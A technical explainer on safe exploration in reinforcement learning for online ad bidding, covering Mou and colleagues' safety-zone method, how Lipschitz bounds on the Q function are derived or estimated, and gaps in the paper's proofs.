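# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with safety zones based on a Lipschitz bound on the Q function

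## Learning on a live system without losing performance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to make a series of decisions by acting, observing the results and adjusting its later choices to collect more of a numerical reward. The software has to try unfamiliar actions to find out how good they are, which is called *exploration*. A bad action is harmless in a video game, but it can lose money or cause damage on a system that spends a customer's money or moves machinery. Safe exploration aims to keep such harm within a limit set beforehand.

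Many working systems already choose actions by an acceptable rule, called the *safe policy*. One way to explore safely is to try only actions within a *safety zone*, a small interval around the action the safe policy would choose. If there is a known limit on how fast long-run performance can change as the action changes, one can compute the most performance that such a small deviation could lose. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to software that bids for advertising space in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*. They tested it in April and May 2022 in live auctions on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba.

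### The bidding task and its vocabulary

When somebody opens a web page with room for an advertisement, the platform auctions that space. Each chance to show an advertisement is called an impression opportunity, or impression for short, and has some value to the advertiser, for instance because the viewer may buy something. The winner receives that value and pays a market price. An advertiser sets a daily budget and wants to win as much value as possible before the money runs out.

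Nobody can do this by hand, because a single bidding period, normally one day, contains billions of impressions, according to *HALO* (2025), a later paper on the same problem. The common solution is to divide the day into steps and have software choose one multiplier per step, which applies to every impression in that step. With a multiplier of 2, an impression worth 0.5 receives a bid of 1.0. Mou and colleagues call this multiplier the "a-bid" and use 96 steps of 15 minutes in the simulated version of their auction. Below, "the bid" means this multiplier unless a price is mentioned.

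The steps depend on one another because they share a budget. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) points out that an advertiser who spends too early in the day misses later opportunities. Spreading the money evenly does not solve the problem either, because the amount and quality of traffic vary over the day. A good bid at nine in the morning therefore depends on the traffic later in the day. This is why researchers treat bidding as a sequence of decisions, and *SEGB* (2026), a paper on generative bidding, still does so.

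In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* is the information the software has when it chooses a bid, which here consists of the budget left, the steps left and the budget already spent. For example, with a budget of 9,600 yuan and even spending so far, the state at nine in the morning is 6,000 yuan left, 60 steps left and 3,600 yuan spent. The *action* is the bid, say 1.2. The *reward* is the total value of the impressions won during the step, so winning three impressions worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives a reward of 1.0. The reward does not include what the advertiser paid for them, which appears only in the next state as a smaller remaining budget.

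An *episode* is one day of bidding. It lasts 96 steps, or fewer if the advertiser's money runs out first. If the money runs out after step 70, the episode ends at 5:30 p.m. Researchers usually *discount* the rewards when adding them up, which means that each reward is multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in each of three successive steps adds up to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The Taobao trial used γ = 0.999, so a reward in the last step of a 96-step day counted for 91% of the same reward in the first.

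A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A simple example is "Bid 1.0 while more than half the budget remains, and 0.8 after that." The *value* of a policy π, written $V(\pi)$, is the average discounted total of the rewards it collects in an episode. This total varies because the auctions differ from day to day. If it is 220 on half of all days and 180 on the other half, the policy has a value of 200.

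Value describes a whole policy, so judging a single action requires the *Q function*. $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy μ from then on. Suppose a bid of 1.0 wins 10 in the current step and leaves enough money for μ to win 18 afterwards. With γ = 0.9, its Q value is 10 + 0.9 × 18 = 26.2. A bid of 1.2 wins 13 now but leaves only enough money for μ to win 14 afterwards, so its Q value is 13 + 0.9 × 14 = 25.6. The higher bid has the higher immediate reward but the lower Q value, a common problem when spending a budget.

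The last term comes from mathematics. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if it changes by at most a constant times the change in its input, and the constant is its Lipschitz constant. For the Q function, with the state held fixed and the action varying, the condition reads

$$|Q^{\mu}(s,a_1) - Q^{\mu}(s,a_2)| \le L_Q\,|a_1 - a_2|.$$

In the example, moving the bid by 0.2 changed the Q value by 0.6, a rate of 3 per unit. If somebody has proved that the rate never exceeds $L_Q = 5$, a move of 0.2 cannot lower the Q value by more than 1.0 in any state, even if nobody has tried the move there. A function with a jump has no such constant, however small the jump. Mou and colleagues call this property "Lipschitz smooth", but they mean Lipschitz continuity.

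### Why a learner has to try actions it does not favour

A learner that knew a policy's true Q function could immediately improve on the policy by choosing the action with the highest Q value in each state. But the learner has only an estimate, the learned Q function $\hat{Q}$, which is usually a neural network fitted to records of past auctions. If the policy that produced the records always bid 1.0 in a certain state, the records contain no outcome for bidding 1.2 in that state, so the estimate for 1.2 is a guess.

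These guesses tend to be too high, a problem researchers call *extrapolation error*. It does more harm than ordinary inaccuracy because training selects the action with the highest estimate. This favours overestimates, so the policy drifts towards actions that do not appear in the data. More records of the same kind do not help, since they also contain only bids of 1.0. Someone has to try a bid of 1.2 to learn its effect.

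Trying a bid of 1.2 means giving up, for that step, the action that looks best on present evidence. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this trade-off between exploring and exploiting what one already knows as one of the challenges peculiar to the field. In the example above, a bid of 1.2 loses the advertiser 0.6 in expected value. If its true Q value had been 20, the loss would have been 6.2, and nobody could have known this beforehand. The outcome of a single quarter of an hour is mostly luck, so the learner has to repeat the experiment many times with the advertiser's money. Money spent on a failed experiment is also unavailable for the rest of the day.

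*Offline reinforcement learning* avoids acting on the live system during training by learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded data. To limit extrapolation error, it keeps the policy away from actions that the data do not cover, but this does not reveal what those actions would have achieved. Mou and colleagues' main reservation is that a fixed set of data is not guaranteed to contain enough of the actions that earn high rewards. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, finds the same bottleneck in generative bidding methods newer than those of 2022, and its remedy also includes a Lipschitz constraint.

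### Why training in a simulator was not enough

Before 2022, most research on automated bidding assumed that a policy still in training must not bid in live auctions. Developers therefore trained policies in a simulator, a virtual advertising system built from historical records, where even absurd bids had no effect on real auctions. USCB, the leading method of the time, used this approach.

A simulator also makes it easy to score a policy. Its developers know the value and price of every simulated impression, so they can use linear programming to calculate the best possible bids. The score, R/R*, is what the policy won divided by what those bids would have won, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A policy that scores 0.90 won 90% of what was possible with perfect foresight.

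Mou and colleagues compared this score with the results of live A/B tests for ten policies. In these tests, one policy bids in one group of auctions and another policy bids in a comparable group.

| Policy | Simulator score (R/R*) | Simulator rank | Live result | Live rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9118 | 1 | −2.50% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.8731 | 2 | +3.10% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.8656 | 3 | −3.20% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.8656 | 4 | +1.20% | 7 |
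| 5 | 0.8594 | 5 | +4.30% | 2 (tie) |
| 6 | 0.8563 | 6 | +4.30% | 2 (tie) |
| 7 | 0.8535 | 7 | +4.40% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8434 | 8 | −1.50% | 8 |
| 9 | 0.8428 | 9 | +3.60% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.8111 | 10 | +3.80% | 4 |

The policy that ranked first in the simulator, with 0.9118 of the optimum, lost 2.50% in the live test and ranked ninth. The policy that ranked seventh in the simulator gained 4.40% and ranked first. Choosing the simulator's top policy would have been worse than choosing one of the ten at random, which would have gained 1.75% on average.

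The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.47, but with only ten policies a figure of that size can easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that a high simulator score is a bad sign. All ten policies also come from the upper end of the scale. Mou and colleagues do not name the baseline for the live percentages, or give margins of error or the number of advertisers behind each test. They say that a score below 0.7 indicates a poor policy and that one above 0.8 does not guarantee a good one, though they still expect higher-scoring policies to do better on the whole. The simulator can therefore probably rule out very poor policies, but here it could not identify the best of several decent ones, which is what a developer of an already good system needs it to do.

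Mou and colleagues trace the failure to two defects. The first concerns how large platforms run their auctions. About a million advertisers may be candidates for a single impression, and the platform has a few milliseconds to decide. It cannot value the impression accurately for each of them, so it holds the auction in two stages. In stage 1, it roughly estimates the impression's value to each advertiser and admits the hundred or so whose bid times estimated value reaches a threshold. In stage 2, it values the impression accurately for those advertisers. The advertiser with the highest bid times value wins, and the second-highest result sets the market price.

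The records of stage 1 are too large to build a simulator from, so the company's simulator contained only stage 2 and omitted every impression for which the advertiser failed to pass stage 1. Suppose an impression has a rough value of 0.4 and the stage 1 threshold is 1.0. An advertiser who bid 2 reached 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and dropped out. A bid of 3 would have reached 1.2, and the advertiser would have entered stage 2 and perhaps won, but the simulator includes neither that chance nor the money it would have cost. For lower bids, the simulator makes the opposite error. If the rough value was 0.6, a bid of 2 reached 1.2 and passed, so the impression is in the records. A bid of 1.5 would reach only 0.9 and fail in the real auction, but the simulator still lets it compete in stage 2. These errors accumulate as a new policy departs further from the one that produced the records, and a much better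 policy may well have to depart a long way.

The second defect is that the simulator fixes the price of each recorded impression at the market price on the day of its auction. In reality, that price depends on the bids of all the other advertisers, whose budgets and bidding software react to what happens. A policy can therefore learn in the simulator to keep buying a certain kind of impression cheaply, because the other advertisers never react there.

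To see the effect under controlled conditions, Mou and colleagues wrote a complete two-stage auction with 100 advertisers as a stand-in for the live system. They then built a reduced simulator from its stage 2 records, as the company does with the real system. Using the same learning algorithm, they trained three policies for one advertiser: one in the complete auction, one in the reduced simulator and one on a fixed set of records from the complete auction. The other 99 advertisers kept their policies. When all three were run in the complete auction, the policy trained there collected the highest rewards and the one trained on fixed records collected the lowest. The algorithm lacked the safeguards of offline reinforcement learning, so the last result is only weak evidence against offline methods, but it does explain why the faulty simulator couldn't simply be replaced with recorded data.

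Mou and colleagues say that improving the simulator, the obvious fix, usually closes little of the gap between it and the live system, because that system is so complex and changes so constantly. They base this on experience and give no measurements. Robotics has the same difficulty, called the "sim2real" problem, and it has proved stubborn there too.

### Safety as a limit on lost value

If the learner is to gather its data in live auctions after all, someone has to say what it may not do. Mou and colleagues write μ_s for the safe policy and π_e for the *exploration policy*, the one that acts on the live system to collect new data. Their requirement is a single inequality:

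$$V(\mu_s) - V(\pi_e) \le \varepsilon_s.$$

The number $\varepsilon_s$ is the *loss allowance*, the largest drop in value that exploration may cause. In the paper's experiments, it is 5% of the safe policy's value. If the safe policy collects an average reward of 200 per day, the exploration policy must average at least 190. The requirement has no upper limit, so the exploration policy may also do better than the safe policy.

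In this setting, "safe" means only that the policy already in use performs acceptably. The safe policy in the Taobao trial was a version of USCB, which had learned in a simulator. It qualified as safe because it had a record of running on the live platform. The inequality only compares two policies, so it still holds if the market changes and both do badly together.

Many other methods of safe exploration certify certain states, or certain actions in certain states, as safe and keep the learner away from everything else. This suits a robot. If driving forward from its current position means hitting a wall, the danger lies in that action in that position and can be recognised immediately. Mou and colleagues argue that in bidding, no single action is dangerous in this way. They say an advertiser can be harmed by using up the budget at a high cost per purchase, probably because the bids have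 been very high for a long time, or by spending hardly anything because the bids have been very low for a long time.

Suppose an advertiser has 9,600 yuan to spend over a day of 96 steps, or 100 yuan per step, and an odd bid triples the spending in one step. The extra 200 yuan is about 2% of the day's budget, and part of it still buys something. If the advertiser repeats the bid at every step, the budget runs out after 32 steps, at eight in the morning, with two thirds of the day left. A rule about single bids would have to either forbid the nearly harmless case or allow the ruinous one. The two cases can be separated only by the total over the whole episode, which $V$ measures.

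The safety zone is stricter than the inequality requires. The inequality would allow an occasional bid far from the safe policy's choice, whereas the zone rules out every bid beyond a fixed distance from it. Mou and colleagues use the zone because nobody can check in advance how a distant bid would affect the day's total, while the effect of a nearby bid has a provable limit.

The requirement constrains only expected performance, so it permits any single action as long as the average stays high enough. Suppose an exploration policy matches the safe policy on 99 days out of 100 and wins nothing on the hundredth. Its expected loss is 1%, well within an allowance of 5%. An advertiser can tolerate one wasted day in a hundred, or the platform can refund it. The same reasoning would be unacceptable for a machine that injures someone on the hundredth day, but the requirement would still allow it.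 It is therefore unsuitable for hazards in which one action can be catastrophic.

Giving the catastrophe an enormous negative reward would lower the average enough to affect the inequality, but it would also shrink the safety zone. The Q function would fall sharply near the dangerous action, and the Lipschitz constant would have to cover the steepest part of that fall, leaving a zone with almost nothing to explore. If the catastrophe set in abruptly at some threshold, there might be no finite Lipschitz constant.

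The discount creates a smaller gap, because $V$ gives later rewards less weight and the advertiser's accounts do not. With the γ of 0.999 from the Taobao trial, the difference is slight. With the 0.99 that Mou and colleagues used in their simulations, a loss in the last step of the day counts for only 38% as much as the same loss in the first, so damage from exploration in the evening looks much smaller in $V$ than it is to the advertiser. Anyone who adopts the requirement for another system should probably state the allowance in the units the customer cares about and then check how the discount affects it.

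To meet the requirement, Mou and colleagues first let the safe policy bid as usual for a while, then use its records to train a first new policy and a Q function by offline reinforcement learning. Next, they deploy the exploration policy. For a stretch of consecutive steps, it draws its bids from the safety zone, whose width depends on the loss allowance and the Lipschitz constant, and favours bids that the learned Q function rates highly. In all other steps, it bids as the safe policy would. They use the new records to train a better policy and a new Q function, which guides the next round of exploration, and repeat the process until the Q function converges. The zone stays centred on the original safe policy, so every round of exploration has the same limit on lost value, regardless of how good the policies trained in between are.

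## Bounding how fast the Q function changes with the action

Bounding the loss from a small deviation from the safe policy requires a value for $L_Q$, the most that the Q function can change per unit change in the bid. This value must also hold for untried bids. Setting it too large makes the safety zone narrower than necessary, so the learner finds out less. If it is too small, exploration can lose more than the loss allowance without the calculation showing it.

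An engineer can obtain a value for $L_Q$ in three ways. The first is to derive it from the rules of the system, and the value then also holds for untried bids if the assumptions about the system are true. The second is to estimate it from recorded results, which can show that $L_Q$ is at least a certain size but cannot rule out a larger value. The third is to build a neural network whose slope cannot exceed a chosen limit, but this restricts only the network's estimate of the Q function, not the true one.

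### Deriving the constant from the auction rules

Mou and colleagues derived their constant from the two-stage auction. An advertiser wins an impression if its bid times the rough value reaches the stage 1 threshold and its bid times the accurate value reaches the stage 2 price. Dividing the threshold by the rough value and the price by the accurate value gives the minimum bid for each stage. If the rough value is 0.4 and the threshold is 1.0, the bid must be at least 2.5 to pass stage 1. If the accurate value is 0.5 and the price is 1.5, the bid must be at least 3 to win stage 2. Any bid of 3 or more therefore wins this impression.

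The reward for a step is the total value of the impressions for which the bid reaches both minimums:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\{a \ge p_j^1/v_j^1,\; a \ge p_j^2/v_j^2\}\,v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is the value of impression $j$, the superscripts mark the two stages, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Theorem 1 limits how fast this reward changes. Suppose the advertiser raises the bid from $a_2$ to $a_1$. The higher bid wins everything the lower one would have won, and perhaps some further impressions. The lower bid missed each of those either by failing stage 1 or by passing stage 1 and losing stage 2. One of the impression's two minimum bids must therefore lie between $a_2$ and $a_1$. The proof allows at most $k_1$ such stage 1 minimums and $k_2$ such stage 2 minimums per unit of bid. Since no impression is worth more than $v_M$, the reward changes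 per unit of bid by at most

$$L_r = (k_1+k_2)\,v_M.$$

Theorem 2 adds the effect on the rest of the day. A Q value is the reward now plus the discounted rewards from the next state $s'$ onwards:

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[Q^{\mu}(s',\mu(s'))].$$

The bid affects the next state only through money. Each additional impression costs at most $p_M$ yuan, so one more unit of bid adds at most $(k_1+k_2)\,p_M$ yuan to the spending. Mou and colleagues assume that the Q function changes by at most $k_3$ per yuan of budget left and at most $k_4$ per yuan of budget already spent. Every yuan spent changes both figures. Multiplying these limits, discounting the result and adding $L_r$ gives

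$$L_Q = [v_M + \gamma(k_3+k_4)\,p_M]\,(k_1+k_2).$$

An invented example shows the size of each part.

| Constant | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_M$ | highest value of one impression | 1 |
| $p_M$ | highest price of one impression, in yuan | 10 |
| $k_1+k_2$ | most additional wins per unit of bid, over both stages | 2 |
| $k_3+k_4$ | most that later reward can change per yuan spent | 0.05 |
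| $\gamma$ | discount factor per step | 0.99 |

With these values, $L_r$ is 2 and $L_Q$ is (1 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 10) × 2 = 2.99. Raising the bid by 0.1 adds at most 0.2 to the reward in the current step. It also adds at most 2 yuan to the spending, which can change later reward by up to 0.1, or 0.099 after discounting. Q therefore changes by at most 0.299.

The formula gives a larger bound than necessary because it adds two effects that normally oppose each other. A higher bid brings more reward now but leaves less money for later. If an extra yuan never reduces the reward the policy earns later, the larger of the two terms is enough, and the constant in the example falls from 2.99 to 2.

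$L_Q$ depends strongly on the highest price, $p_M$. In Mou and colleagues' simulated auction, $p_M$ is 1,000 yuan. With the other values from the table, $L_Q$ would then be 101, and a safety zone based on it would be about 34 times narrower.

The values of $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on how closely the minimum bids are spaced. The simulated auction has up to 500 impressions per step and allows bids from 0 to 1,000. If 500 minimum bids were spread evenly over that range, raising the bid by 1 would pass 0.5 of them on average. If they all lay within a range of 100, raising the bid by 1 within that range would pass 5. The constant has to be large enough for the part of the range where the minimum bids are densest. Mou and colleagues argue that the constants are usually not very large, and illustrate the first assumption with data from one simulated day.

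### Gaps in the two proofs

An independent line-by-line check of the proofs, not a published critique, found several gaps. Most can be repaired, but the repairs change what an engineer has to measure.

The paper's first assumption is that $n \le k\,a$ at each stage, where $n$ is the number of impressions won with bid $a$. This limits the total number of wins, but the proof requires a limit on the additional wins from a higher bid. Suppose 100 impressions all become winnable at a bid of 10. The assumption holds with $k = 10$, because the number won never exceeds 10 times the bid. But raising the bid from 9.99 to 10.01 wins all 100, while the proof allows at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 additional wins per stage.

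Mou and colleagues probably meant the stronger condition, since they defend the assumption by arguing that if a slightly higher bid could win far more impressions, advertisers would exploit this and the system would become unstable. Stating the assumption as a limit on additional wins closes the gap in the logic, but the stability argument does not show that the limit holds in a real market. Many similar impressions with the same strongest rival could easily have minimum bids close together, so a slightly higher bid could win many of them. Checking this would require counting such impressions in the auction records.

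Even the stronger condition cannot hold exactly on any particular day. Impressions come in whole numbers, so the reward is a step function of the bid. It stays flat until the bid reaches the minimum needed to win another impression, then jumps by the value of that impression. Because of these jumps, the reward has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Averaging over random prices removes the jumps. Suppose the minimum bids of the 100 impressions vary from day to day and are equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15. Within that range, each extra unit of bid adds 10 wins on average, so raising the bid from 9.99 to 10.01 adds 0.2. The repaired theorem applies to this average, which is enough for the safety requirement because that also concerns expected value, but it gives no limit for a single day. The repair fails if many minimum bids coincide every day, for example because the platform sets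 a fixed minimum price for impressions with the same estimated value.

The proof of Theorem 2 has another gap in how it handles the next bid. Mou and colleagues shorten $Q^{\mu}(s',\mu(s'))$ to $Q^{\mu}(s')$ and then apply $k_3$ and $k_4$. Those constants describe a change in the budget while the bid stays the same, but the next bid under μ depends on the budget. Suppose μ bids 1.0 while more than half the budget remains and 0.8 after that. If a slightly higher bid now costs one more yuan, and that yuan brings the remaining budget down to half, the next bid falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Neither constant covers the effect of that fall, although the theorem is supposed to hold for every policy.

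The simplest fix is to assume that one more yuan changes the expected reward for the rest of the day under μ by at most $k$, including any effect on μ's own bids. The formula then holds with $k$ in place of $k_3+k_4$. A platform could estimate $k$ by giving similar advertisers slightly different budgets.

Alternatively, one can require that the policy's bid changes by at most $L_{\mu}$ per yuan. The constant for each step then depends on the constant for the next:

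$$L_t = (k_1+k_2)\,[v_M + \gamma\,p_M\,(k_3+k_4+L_{\mu}L_{t+1})].$$

With the values in the table and $L_{\mu} = 0.001$, the constant rises only from 2.99 to 3.05. With $L_{\mu} = 0.05$, it reaches about 185 at the start of a 96-step day, and with 0.1 it is too large to be useful. A policy that lowers its bid evenly from 1 to 0 while spending 9,600 yuan has an $L_{\mu}$ of about 0.0001, so a smooth policy easily meets the condition. Only the safe policy has to meet it, because the calculation of lost value uses only that policy's Q function.

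Some smaller errors can be fixed without changing the result. The proof of Theorem 2 replaces the Q function with a straight-line approximation and uses "≈" where a guarantee needs "≤". Since the slopes are bounded everywhere, the mean value theorem gives the inequality exactly. A later line bounds the additional spending by the additional reward times $p_M/v_M$. This fails for an impression worth 0.1 that costs 10 yuan, because the bound would be only 1 yuan. Using the number of additional wins times $p_M$ as the bound avoids the error and leads to the same formula.

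The derivation simplifies the auction in two ways. It claims that a higher bid wins every impression a lower bid would win, but this can fail near the end of the budget, because the higher bid may use up the money partway through a step and miss later impressions. The derivation also ignores how other advertisers react, although Mou and colleagues criticise the company's simulator for the same omission. The resulting error is probably small when one advertiser changes its bids slightly, but it could be larger when thousands do so at once, as in the Taobao trial, where 10,000 advertisers collected data.

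After these repairs, the derivation gives a guarantee that holds on average, provided that its constants are right. Those constants are easier to measure than the Q function. The platform can estimate $k_1$ and $k_2$ by counting minimum bids in its records, though it would need at least a sample of the stage 1 records, which are too large to use in full. Because the repaired theorem concerns averages, it can use a limit on the average price of the additional impressions instead of the highest price. If that average never exceeds 10 yuan, a rare price of 1,000 yuan no longer raises the constant from 2.99 to 101.

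### The general formula and its condition

Most systems have more complicated rules than an auction. In *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) derived a constant that limits the slope of the Q function for decision problems in general. They needed it to work out how far around a given state the best action remains the best.

The derivation uses three constants. $L_r$ limits how fast the reward changes with the state and the action, $L_P$ does the same for the next state, and $L_{\pi}$ limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state. Because the next state is random, $L_P$ limits the change in its probability distribution, measured by the Kantorovich distance. This distance is roughly how far the outcomes of one distribution would have to move, on average, to turn it into another.

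The argument works backwards from the end. With one step left, the Q function is simply the reward, so its constant is $L_r$. Suppose that with $n$ steps left the constant is $L_n$. Changing the current action by one unit moves the next state by up to $L_P$. This affects later rewards directly and also through the policy's next action, which moves by up to $L_{\pi}$ for each unit of change in the state. With one more step to go, the constant is therefore

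$$L_{n+1} = L_r + \gamma L_P(1+L_{\pi})\,L_n.$$

If the multiplier $\gamma L_P(1+L_{\pi})$ is below 1, each additional step adds less than the one before, and the constants approach

$$L_Q = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P(1+L_{\pi})}.$$

The condition is hard to meet. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_P = 1$ and $L_{\pi} = 0.5$, the multiplier is 1.485 and the denominator is −0.485, so the formula would give a negative slope limit, which is meaningless. The step-by-step version gives a finite limit for a day of 96 steps, but it is about 6 × 10¹⁶ times $L_r$. Even for a policy that takes the same action in every state, with $L_{\pi} = 0$, the slope limit is 100 times $L_r$. With $L_{\pi} = 0.01$, it is 10,000 times $L_r$.

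An $L_P$ of 1 means that a difference between two states neither grows nor shrinks in one step. This is not an extreme assumption. For example, an advertiser who starts a step with one more yuan usually still has it at the end. In some physical systems, $L_P$ can be well below 1. If friction brings a machine back towards the same resting position whatever happened before, differences between its states shrink.

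Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that the Q function may still have a Lipschitz constant when the condition fails, though this is no longer guaranteed. The formula assumes that every effect is as large as possible and that all effects push the same way at every step, but later decisions often compensate for earlier ones. For instance, a bidding policy that has overspent can lower its next bid, and the formula counts that change as additional harm. They add that an upper bound obtained directly from the Q function would be just as good and probably better in practice, but that computing $L_Q$ may be the crucial bottleneck of their method.

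The bidding result depends heavily on its second assumption. In the invented example, one unit of bid can add 20 yuan of spending, so in those units $L_P$ would have to be at least 20 and the general formula would give no bound. Mou and colleagues get a usable constant by assuming a limit on how much later rewards depend on the budget, a limit the general derivation has to prove. The assumption is plausible for a large budget that buys many small items. Applying the method to another system requires a similar reason to believe that small changes in state have small consequences.

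### Q functions with jumps

Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* that the Q function of the best policy is discontinuous in many typical problems, especially those that reward reaching a goal.

Their example is a swimmer in a river who moves along a line. Each stroke moves the swimmer by a chosen amount, and the current pushes back by a fixed amount. Reaching the point 1 upstream earns a large reward and ends the episode, while drifting down to −1 earns a small one. Suppose the strongest stroke gains 0.2 against the current. A swimmer at 0.60 can reach the goal in two strokes, but a swimmer at 0.599 needs three, so the reward is discounted by an extra factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, the value drops by 10% however small the gap between the two positions. A slightly weaker stroke can leave the swimmer just short of 0.60, so the Q function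 also jumps as the action changes.

Randomness smooths these jumps, as it does in the auction. Gottesman and colleagues added noise to the swimmer's movement with a standard deviation of 3% of the strongest stroke. The jumps disappeared, but the steepest slope remained much larger than the function's general slope. So even when averaging over random outcomes makes the Lipschitz constant finite, it may still be too large to be useful.

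Their alternative ignores changes over very short distances. For a chosen distance α, the coarse-grained constant is the steepest slope between any two points at least α apart:

$$L_{\alpha} = \sup\left\{\frac{|Q(x)-Q(x')|}{d(x,x')} : d(x,x') \ge \alpha\right\}.$$

Here $x$ is a state-action pair, $d$ is the distance between two such pairs, and "sup" means the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. If the Q function is bounded, $L_{\alpha}$ is finite for every α above zero, even when the function has jumps. As α shrinks to zero, $L_{\alpha}$ approaches the ordinary Lipschitz constant.

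The drawback is a weaker limit for close points. If two points are further apart than α, their values differ by at most $L_{\alpha}$ times the distance $d$, as usual. The definition doesn't directly limit the difference between closer points, so one has to compare both with a third point that is far enough from each, which gives a limit of $L_{\alpha}(d+2\alpha)$. For example, if $L_{\alpha} = 3$ and α = 0.1, moving the bid by 0.2 can change the Q function by at most 0.6, but the limit for a move of only 0.05 is 0.75.

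Exploration in a safety zone consists of small moves, but $L_{\alpha}$ can still bound their effect if α is chosen suitably. A move shorter than α lowers Q by at most $3\alpha L_{\alpha}$, and a longer move lowers it by at most $L_{\alpha}$ times its length. If the zone's half-width ξ is at least 3α, Q is therefore at most $L_{\alpha}\,\xi$ lower anywhere in the zone than at its centre, as if $L_{\alpha}$ were an ordinary Lipschitz constant. Gottesman and colleagues do not show this, but it follows from their bounds. The whole-number jumps in the auction reward would then not be a problem, as long as they are small compared with the changes across the zone.

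It would be unsafe to put $L_{\alpha}$ into an existing formula without this check. Gottesman and colleagues did something similar in a swimmer experiment, giving a learning algorithm different finite values in place of the true constant, which is infinite. The total reward over 50 episodes was highest with a value of about 1, which matched the general slope of the function. Larger values made the algorithm explore too much and smaller ones too little. But that algorithm used the constant to decide which actions were still worth trying, so a wrong value only reduced its reward in a simulation. In a safety zone, a value that is too small exposes the customer to a loss that the calculation had ruled out.

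### Estimating the constant from recorded results

One can estimate $L_Q$ from data instead of deriving it from theory, by taking pairs of bids tried in the same state, dividing the difference in results by the difference in bids, and keeping the largest ratio. Even with perfect measurements, this gives only a lower estimate, because the Q function may be steeper between the bids in the data.

Suppose the Q function is flat except between bids of 1.204 and 1.206, where it falls by 1, a slope of 500 in magnitude. If the records contain only bids of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the largest ratio of change in Q to change in bid between any two of them is 10. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that no set of samples can give an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant without further assumptions, because the function may change steeply over very small distances.

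They consider $L_{\alpha}$ easier to bound from above, and say that sampling at intervals of about α is enough. This is true of the example just given, where $L_{0.1}$ is 10, but not in general. If the Q function falls by 6 within a very narrow band of bids and then recovers, samples on either side will miss the band. Points inside it are still more than α away from many points outside, so the true $L_{0.1}$ is close to 60 while the samples show no slope. Such a band seems unlikely in an auction, because a higher bid wins everything a lower one does, but it is quite possible on a machine with a resonance, which shakes violently at one speed.

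Gottesman and colleagues also give a bound on $L_{\alpha}$ that does not depend on samples. If an agent can get from a poor state to a nearby better one within a few steps, the values of the two states cannot differ by more than the reward lost in getting there. This argument works for a swimmer but not for an advertiser, who cannot recover money already spent.

Measurements are also noisy. If daily totals are 180 or 220 with equal probability, each is 20 away from the average, which is what a Q value describes. Estimating the slope between two bids 0.1 apart with a standard error of 1 would take about 80,000 days of records for each bid, from comparable states. With fewer records, dividing chance differences by such a small distance produces slopes that are far too large, and taking the largest of many ratios selects the most exaggerated one. The estimate can therefore be too high or too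 low.

The safe policy's records also contain few bids other than its own, so they provide the least information about the bids for which the constant is needed. Collecting the missing data means exploring before the constant is available to limit the loss. A reasonable compromise is to start with a derived constant and use new measurements only to check it. One reliable slope above the derived value proves that an assumption was wrong, but no number of lower slopes can confirm the constant.

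### Limiting the slope of a neural network

A network's slope is much easier to control than the environment's. Each layer of a typical network multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the weight matrix, and then applies a simple function to every result. The largest singular value of the matrix is the most it can stretch the difference between two inputs. *Spectral normalization* divides the matrix by this value, so that the matrix can no longer stretch any difference. The usual simple functions do not stretch differences either. The stretch limits of successive layers multiply, so four layers with a limit of 1 make a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. To allow a slope of 2.5, one could rescale each layer to a limit of about 1.26.

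*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses this technique for a robot arm. The system monitors a policy that has learned from human demonstrations to pick up objects. It scores how visible, recognisable and graspable the target object is, and a four-layer network predicts the lowest score for the rest of the attempt. The paper calls this prediction a Q function, although it is a minimum and not a sum of rewards. If the prediction falls below zero, the system adjusts the robot's action step by step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. *TAIL-Safe* limits the slope of the prediction because abrupt changes would make these corrections erratic.

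Ahmed and Begum state a limit of 2.5. To check it, they compared 10,000 randomly chosen inputs with slightly altered copies and found a largest ratio of 2.31. This result is consistent with the limit but could not establish it, because a sample can miss inputs where the ratio is larger. They nevertheless use 2.31 as the network's constant in a later argument about small flaws in the computer-generated images their system uses, although only 2.5 would be justified there.

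Even the figure of 2.5 needs an explanation, because the reported target for the largest singular value in every layer is 1.0, which should limit the whole network to a slope of 1. A ratio of 2.31 is then possible only if something else increases the slope, such as a rescaling of the inputs or outputs, or if the normalization was inexact. Anyone who relies on such a limit should calculate it from the trained network's weights.

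The choice of slope limit also affects the network's performance. Ahmed and Begum tried 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 and found 2.5 best. They report that performance fell below 2.0, because the network could no longer fit the data, and above 3.0, where the corrections began to oscillate, although 3.0 was the highest value they listed. In a separate test from 200 unsafe starting points, the corrections succeeded 20% of the time with an unconstrained network and 35% with the slope limit. The rate reached 100% only when they also trained the network to have a clear peak around the demonstrated actions.

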